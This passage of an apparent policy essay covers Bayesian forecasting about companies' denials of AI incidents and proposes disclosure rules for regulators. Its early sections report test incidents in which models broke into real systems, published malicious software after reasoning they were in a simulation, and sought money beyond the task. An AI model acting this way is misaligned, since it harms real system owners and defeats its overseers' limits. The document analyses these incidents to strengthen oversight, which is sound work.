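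The second concern, that the behaviour was a failure of alignment, is harder to word as a proposition. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "closer to" an operational failure, and that the distinction was not perfectly sharp. It thus denied that misalignment was the main cause, but did not rule out that misalignment contributed. The proposition here is the weaker one, that by 31 December 2026 Anthropic or an outside investigator with the transcripts will have concluded publicly that misalignment contributed to at least one of the three incidents.

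The facts in the statement justified a fairly high prior. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026. It also tried to obtain money to get a phone number for an email account. Anthropic conceded that going to these lengths fell short of ideal behaviour.

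The chance of knowing is low for this concern because the investigators had worked for only a week and relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. The chance of a false denial is higher than for the count of incidents, because a phrase like "closer to" is hard to prove false and a company with private doubts might still use it.

| Alignment failure | Low | Middle | High |
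|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Chance of knowing, *k* | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a false denial relative to *s* | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Probability after the statement | 23% | 59% | 84% |
| Chance of a public finding by 31 December, *r* | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Forecast | 12% | 42% | 76% |

Neither forecast gets credit for outside review, since METR's review was only planned. The obvious times to recheck the forecasts were when Anthropic released a transcript of the Mythos 5 attack, which it had promised within a week, and later, when METR's findings came out.

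### What September revealed

Both propositions came true. On 31 August Anthropic attributed the incidents to a security failure and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September it reported the fourth incident and withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed.

| Brier score | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
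| Further incidents | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Alignment failure | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

By these scores alone, the high estimates did best, and answering 50% to both questions would have beaten the middle estimates. But an event with a 19% chance should happen about one time in five, so a single miss doesn't show that 19% was wrong. The two questions also aren't separate tests, because the same hurried investigation produced both errors.

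Changing the inputs now could easily make both forecasts look good. A lower coverage and a higher prior, for example, would make the fourth incident seem predictable, although with an 80% chance of a public report the forecast could not exceed 80% even if a fourth incident were certain. The inputs in these tables were also chosen after September, when the answers were known, so the example shows how to do the calculation but not how accurate it is. Forecasters can measure accuracy only with numbers they write down beforehand and don't change.

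Forecasters can still reasonably make a modest change next time. They can keep the 60% estimate for the chance of knowing about any one incident, since the July search found three of the four incidents now known, but they need a lower *k* for early explanations of a model's behaviour.

Who turned out to be right also depends on how the claim was worded. Anthropic's July statement that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own has held up, since the September assessment found no such goal either. The claim that misalignment was not the main cause remains open to argument, because Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The weaker claim that misalignment contributed to them has clearly proved true.

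Independent evidence on the same model came in October. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the UK institute's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A forecaster who had followed this advice in July would have started with a prior nearer 85% than 65%.

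### How one outsider read the risk report

Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's August risk report is a good example of an outsider updating on a disclosure, although he gives no numbers. He judged Anthropic's candour about its mistakes separately from the level of risk, and counted the candour as a moderately positive update. But he assumed that the company had offered the best arguments it could find for low risk, and he had expected stronger ones. Citing conservation of expected evidence, he said his confidence that the risk was low went "modestly down".

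For example, using invented numbers, suppose a reader puts 30% on the risk being higher than low. The company would find strong arguments for low risk 60% of the time if the risk were low and 45% of the time if it were higher. If it offers only weak arguments, the likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.40, or about 1.4, which raises the reader's estimate from 30% to 37%. A document meant to reassure can therefore increase a reader's concern even if the reader trusts the company to be honest.

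Mowshowitz thought the news was modestly good if the report included a large share of all failures of similar size, and bad if it included only a small share. He was a bit worried because Anthropic called the failures only a representative sample and had redacted at least one item in full. He also complained that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. He was inclined to rate the risk medium, but without definitions nobody can tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the facts. Step 1 is meant to prevent that kind of dispute.

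Anthropic wrote that an unreleased model called Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but that the improvement was smaller than an earlier large jump. Mowshowitz guessed from this comparison that Model 2 was several releases ahead. One reader replied that a company a few months from a huge share sale had every incentive to keep excitement high, so an admission that the improvement was smaller probably meant that it was disappointing. They disagree about *s*, how often a company with an ordinary model would choose those words.

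### Research on weighing official statements

Few researchers have studied how forecasters should weigh official statements, or how well they do it. The closest evidence from finance is *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), which found that what managers say on calls with investors can shift analysts' forecasts considerably. It advises analysts to separate substance from rhetoric, since managers may stress a topic for strategic reasons. It does not test denials specifically.

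*A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* explains that several psychological models of how people respond to a source's claims split the source's credibility into expertise (the capability to give accurate information) and trustworthiness (the intention to give it). This is close to the split between the chance that an organisation knows and the chance that it issues a false denial. In two experiments by Harris, Hahn and colleagues, people's ratings of claims backed by an expert broadly matched such a model.

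*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) also accounts for a source's bias. In the model, a biased source makes whichever claim suits its side, an impartial expert tells the truth, and an impartial non-expert answers at random. Young and de‐Wit tested the model in two studies by showing people conversations about whether a government policy in a fictional democracy had worked. Participants estimated what the listener should believe before and after hearing a source's verdict, and the model predicted their answers well.

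Applied to a company, the model shows how much bias costs. Suppose there is an even chance that the company denies everything regardless of the facts, and an 80% chance that it is an expert on its own systems. Then:

chance of a denial if the concern is true = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

chance of a denial if the concern is false = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.95

A denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.58, which lowers a 20% probability that the concern is true to 13%. An admission has a ratio of 0.45/0.05, or 9, which raises it from 20% to 69%. Companies that know nothing about a problem usually say that all is well, whereas the model assumes they answer at random, so their denials are slightly weaker evidence than the model implies.

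These experiments show how ordinary people update on political claims, but not that their beliefs end up accurate. Nobody has tested professional forecasters on corporate denials in the same way.

### Objections

Critics can fairly object that the numbers are invented, but someone who takes a denial "with a pinch of salt" is also using a ratio, just an unstated one that nobody can check later. Writing the numbers down also shows which ones matter. In the forecast about further incidents, changing only the prior from 30% to 70% moves the middle probability after the statement from 16% to 52%. Changing only the likelihood ratio from 0.19 to 0.71 moves it from 16% to 42%. Two people who disagreed about the fourth incident would therefore have gained at least as much from arguing about the prior as from arguing about how far to trust Anthropic.

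The objection is valid against false precision. A forecaster who reports 19% without the range from 3% to 50% claims knowledge that nobody had. Scoring also corrects bad inputs slowly. Even if 20% is the right forecast for each of 50 separate concerns, anywhere from 5 to 15 could easily come true by chance, and collecting 50 similar denials would take years.

Another objection is that discounting every statement punishes candour. Outsiders who follow the bias model give a company full blame for an admission and little credit for a denial. If they also give a described search no more credit than an undescribed one, the company has no reason to describe its searches.

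Forecasters should trust a company's denials more after it has admitted a fault. In Young and de‐Wit's model, a source biased towards denial never admits anything, so one admission proves that the company is impartial. Its next denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and lowers the probability of a concern from 20% to 3% instead of 13%. Real companies can admit small faults in order to be believed about large ones, so a single admission should count for much less than it does in the model. It should still count for something, and for more if the fault was serious and nobody outside had found it.

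One developer's admission should also raise the estimated risk of incidents at its competitors. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported break-ins during tests in July, an outsider should have thought similar incidents more likely at every developer that ran similar tests. The higher estimate applies to each developer until it reviews its own tests, as Anthropic urged others to do, and publishes the result.

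Insiders know more than outsiders, and no calculation can recover evidence that a company keeps to itself, such as the estimate in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. But on 30 July even Anthropic did not know about the fourth incident. Insiders' main advantage was that they could find out how good the search was.

Outsiders can use the method to decide what to ask organisations. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Good answers might have raised the middle chance of knowing from 60% to 86%, which would have lowered the probability of a further incident from 32% to 19%. Bad answers might have cut the chance of knowing to 36%, which would have raised the probability of a further incident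 to 40%.

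## What regulators can require

When members of Congress asked OpenAI how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits, the company did not answer. A regulator with legal powers can require an answer. Outsiders have to estimate how likely a company would be to know of a problem, how likely it would be to falsely deny one, and what its silence implies. The requirements worth imposing are those that change at least one of these.

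| Requirement | Quantity it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Put the same written questions to every developer and publish refusals | What silence implies | Outsiders can tell a refusal from a lack of occasion to speak |
| Describe the search behind any "no evidence" statement | Chance of knowing | Outsiders can estimate it, and companies have a reason to raise it |
| Have a named officer sign | Chance of a false denial, and to some extent the chance of knowing | One person risks a penalty and has reason to ask staff for proof |
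| Correct false statements by a deadline | What silence implies | A statement becomes more credible the longer it stands |
| Let outside reviewers spot-check transcripts | Both chances | Reviewers can catch gaps in a search and false claims about it |
| Protect staff who contradict an official account | Chance of a false denial | Exposure becomes more likely |

### How the requirements work

Almost all developers currently say nothing about incidents, so one developer's silence is weak evidence. Suppose 95% of developers without an incident stay silent, and 99% of those with one do. Silence then raises an outsider's estimate that a developer has had an incident from 20% to only 21%. If a regulator asks every developer directly, and 10% of those without an incident and 50% of those with one refuse to answer, a refusal raises the estimate from 20% to 56%. The form should let a company reply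 that it has not searched for incidents, because otherwise companies that have never looked will answer "no".

A deadline for correcting false statements makes old statements more informative. Suppose that after a company's denial, an outsider still sees a 15% chance that the denial is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the company has a 60% chance of finding out within a year. If the company would publish only 20% of such discoveries, a year without a correction lowers the outsider's estimate to 13%. If a deadline raises the share published to 90%, the estimate falls to about 8%. The deadline should run from the date any employee or contractor first reports the error internally, and the regulator should be able to see that date. OpenAI's voluntary deadlines don't give regulators access to it.

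Random checks are poor at finding rare incidents. Anthropic found three break-ins in its July review, spread over six of 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Random checks are much better at testing whether a company searched what it says it searched. If a company claims to have covered every run but skipped 1% of them, a reviewer who picks 300 runs at random and asks for proof that the company searched each one has a 95% chance of catching the gap. The reviewer has to pick from a list the searchers did not compile, such as the billing records for computing time, because a sample drawn from the company's own index can't include runs missing from that index.

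Staff protection works best if the people who know the facts see the official answer before it goes out. A regulator could require companies to send the draft to everyone who worked on the search and let them object directly to the regulator. If ten people see a false answer and each has an independent 2% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 18%. If protection raises each person's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one objects rises to 89%. California already bars developers from punishing staff for certain disclosures to the authorities. Protection helps less when the staff share the blame, as at Volkswagen.

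### A model question and answer

A question should name the act, the period and the kinds of activity it covers, so that a company can't answer a narrower one:

> Between 1 July and 30 September, did any AI model your company built or ran enter or change someone else's computer system without the owner's permission? Include training, testing and internal use, and work contractors did for you. Answer "yes", "none found" or "not searched". If "yes", give the date, model and effect of each case, and the date your staff first noticed it. Whatever your answer, state which records you searched and which you did not, how you searched them, and what share of such cases you think the search would miss, with your evidence.

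An adequate answer, with invented figures, might be:

> We found no cases. We searched 36 million of the 40 million transcripts from this period. A testing contractor holds the other 4 million and will hand them over by 30 November. An AI monitor read the recorded actions in each transcript, but not the model's explanations of them, and flagged 5,200 transcripts, all of which staff read. Before the search, a separate team hid 60 altered transcripts among the records, each showing a break-in, and the search caught 48. We estimate that it would find 72% of cases (90% of the records × 80% of the cases in them). The planted cases resembled public incidents, so the search may miss a larger share of unfamiliar cases. Signed by the chief safety officer, 20 October.

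If the company is honest, this answer has a likelihood ratio of about 0.28 and lowers a 20% concern to about 7%. A bare "we have no evidence of any such incident" would lower it to about 18%.

A regulator can also use the answer to decide what to ask next. With only sixty planted cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. The contractor's records are a bigger worry, because the three break-ins Anthropic found in the July review and the fourth it found later all happened in a partner's test environment. If half of all incidents were in the 4 million unsearched transcripts, the search would find only 40% of them, and the concern would fall only to 13%.

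### What changed when signatures became compulsory

Officer signatures have the longest track record of these requirements. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed US company to sign its quarterly and annual reports. Under section 302, they certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. Section 906 adds criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison for knowingly signing a false certification and up to twenty for doing so wilfully, according to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes Oxley Statute*.

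In June 2002, just before the Act, the SEC ordered the top two officers of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, reports that more than 95% of the 688 companies with an August deadline signed on time. The rest were all in bankruptcy or in well-publicised accounting trouble.

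Researchers disagree about whether investors learned anything when executives had to certify their companies' accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* found that share prices didn't react to signatures or to failures to sign, whereas *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that shares in companies that signed rose on average. Hirtle looked at 40 bank holding companies, all of which signed, and estimated that their shares gained 0.85% to 1%. She thinks signatures mattered more for banks because outsiders find banks hard to assess. The same reasoning would apply to AI developers, but a rise in the share price shows only that investors were reassured, perhaps wrongly.

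A company can inflate its profits by adjusting accounting estimates or by changing business decisions, such as cutting research to meet a target. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, measured both in 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. Manipulation of estimates rose until 2002 and then fell significantly, while manipulation through business decisions, which is harder to detect, had been falling and then rose. An AI company that had to sign its statements might likewise keep them true by moving a risky test to a contractor or recording less of what its models do.

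Later work casts doubt on both trends. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) supported many of the earlier conclusions but found that the trends depended on some choices of method. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* (Espahbodi, Espahbodi and colleagues, 2021) used data from 1996 to 2018 and found that manipulation of estimates fell at first and then returned to its old level, and that manipulation through business decisions fell. The fall in manipulation through business decisions depends on five extra control variables. Without them, some measures rose, as in the earlier research.

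None of these studies isolates the effect of the signatures, because the Act also brought in stricter audits and a new audit regulator. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act caused this was weak. The Act applied to all large listed companies at once, which left researchers no comparison group. One study cited in the review found that the share of detected frauds revealed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%. Auditors' closer checking may therefore have mattered more than the officers' signatures.

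Enforcement was also light. *SOX 302 Certifications* (Zito, 2007) reviewed the first five years of cases and found that the SEC pursued false certifications only alongside fraud or serious accounting irregularities. Two federal appeals courts refused to infer that an officer had meant to deceive from a false certification alone. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) found that the SEC had not seriously enforced section 302 in more than two decades, and that most cases named officers of smaller companies. Prosecutors had trouble with section 906 too. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, in the first trial of a chief executive on that charge. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* quotes a lawyer as saying the acquittal showed that such cases "are not slam-dunks".

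*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings. This doesn't show that compulsory signatures would make other companies honest. A voluntary signature is informative partly because companies with something to hide can decline to sign, and most of them will sign if they have to.

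Compulsory signatures may do more to inform officers than to deter lies. Zito describes how executives began asking junior staff to sign supporting certificates. In an AI company, the same practice could bring a monitoring team's doubts to the person who signs. But signing can also become a formality. Executives at the hospital company Tenet Healthcare signed such certificates while, according to the SEC, they were inflating its profits.

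On this evidence, a regulator should expect signatures to have only a modest effect. It should have the officer sign a description of the search rather than an opinion about risk, because it is much easier to prove that a claim about which records somebody searched is false.

### Costs and remedies

Officers who are liable for what they sign will prefer vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18% and a maximum of 34%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had kept its word. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves, and a regulator can get clearer answers by defining the terms, offering a fixed set of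 answers and publishing any evasive answer as a refusal.

Fixed questions cover only the problems the regulator thought of. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that under Sarbanes-Oxley companies had come to design their controls to satisfy auditors rather than to work, and that this culture risked valuing checklists over judgement. It would help a little to end the form with an open question about anything else a regulator would want to know, though companies could easily answer it vaguely.

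Compulsory disclosure may also discourage voluntary disclosure, because a company whose admissions can be used against it has a reason to disclose only what is required. The best remedy is good-faith protection, which would shield a company from penalties for a volunteered warning or a prompt correction unless it knew the statement was false. In a study of accounting controls summarised by the American Accounting Association, companies that disclosed weaknesses faced more penalties than those that did not, which shows why this protection is needed. Of the 525 companies that stayed silent, 314 admitted the weakness only when they restated their accounts.

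But if good faith excuses every sincere mistake, it also excuses companies that never checked, so the protection should apply only to a company that has carried out a search and described it. The researchers also called for stricter enforcement against companies that fail to warn, and a regulator probably needs both this enforcement and the good-faith protection.

Some details that would make an answer convincing could also help an attacker or a rival. Charnock and colleagues sort information about developers' internally used models by who should receive it.

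| Subject | Public | Regulators or trusted reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores and broad differences from released models | Detailed use of computing power |
| Use | Kinds of task, such as coding or generating training data | Which training pipelines the models work in, and how independently |
| Safeguards | Training methods and general kinds of monitoring | How particular monitors work |
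| Governance | Prohibited uses and how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

One recommendation is a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A company could publish the coverage, method and estimated miss rate of a search, and give the planted cases and the monitor's instructions to the regulator in confidence. The location of any open gap in monitoring should also stay confidential until the company has closed it.

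Charnock and colleagues concede that such reports are hard to verify, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later count against them. That seems optimistic, since most of the companies Rice and Weber studied had stated in writing that their controls were effective when they weren't. Confidential reporting also leaves the public relying on the regulator, which may not have enough staff to read the reports closely. Spot checks are therefore more important for the confidential part of a report than for the public part.

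The most serious drawback of requiring companies to disclose problems is that they may stop looking for them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a problem, and a thorough search would certainly find it. Publishing the problem would cost the company $50 million. If the problem exists and the company doesn't search, there is a 10% chance that somebody else will expose it, which would cost the company $100 million. Searching then costs an average of $10 million (0.2 × $50 million), and not searching costs an average of $2 million (0.2 × 0.1 × $100 million). Leaving aside the benefit of fixing the problem, the company is better off not searching.

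A regulator can make searching the cheaper choice by penalising a company more than $8 million for skipping the search, or by letting it report in confidence. If a confidential report costs the company only $5 million, searching costs an average of $1 million, which is less than not searching. The penalty works only if the regulator can tell a real search from a token one, so the miss rate matters. Outsiders don't see confidential reports, so they can infer less from the company's public silence. A reasonable compromise is to publish a summary after a fixed period, such as 90 days, though this would still discourage searching to a lesser degree.

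These rules also cost money, and according to Coates and Srinivasan, Sarbanes-Oxley's costs fell disproportionately on smaller companies. The largest US companies spent an average of $5.9 million each complying with its internal-control rules in the first year. A developer that raises billions could easily afford that, but a small one might not be able to, so the full set of requirements should apply only to the largest developers.

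### What to do with an unsupported denial

Until such rules exist, most denials will reach regulators without evidence. A regulator should respond to an unsupported denial by asking for the evidence, and should not close the file because of it. A general denial with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 lowers the probability of a serious problem from 20% to 17%, which is too small a drop to justify closing a file that was opened at 20%.

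In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 organisations had a problem and 75 issued denials. A regulator that closed the files on those 75 would miss 11 of the 20 problems. In eight of those 11 cases, the organisation itself didn't know about the problem and would have benefited from being asked.

An outsider is left with the 17% estimate, but a regulator can find out more. A reply close to the model answer lowers the concern to about 7%, while a refusal raises it to 50% at the refusal rates assumed earlier. The denial is still useful because it commits the company to a specific claim that the regulator can test.

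Regulators with few staff will have to close some files without checking the company's denial, and should start with those where the possible harm is smallest. They should record this in each file so that the company can't later cite the closure as proof that it was cleared.
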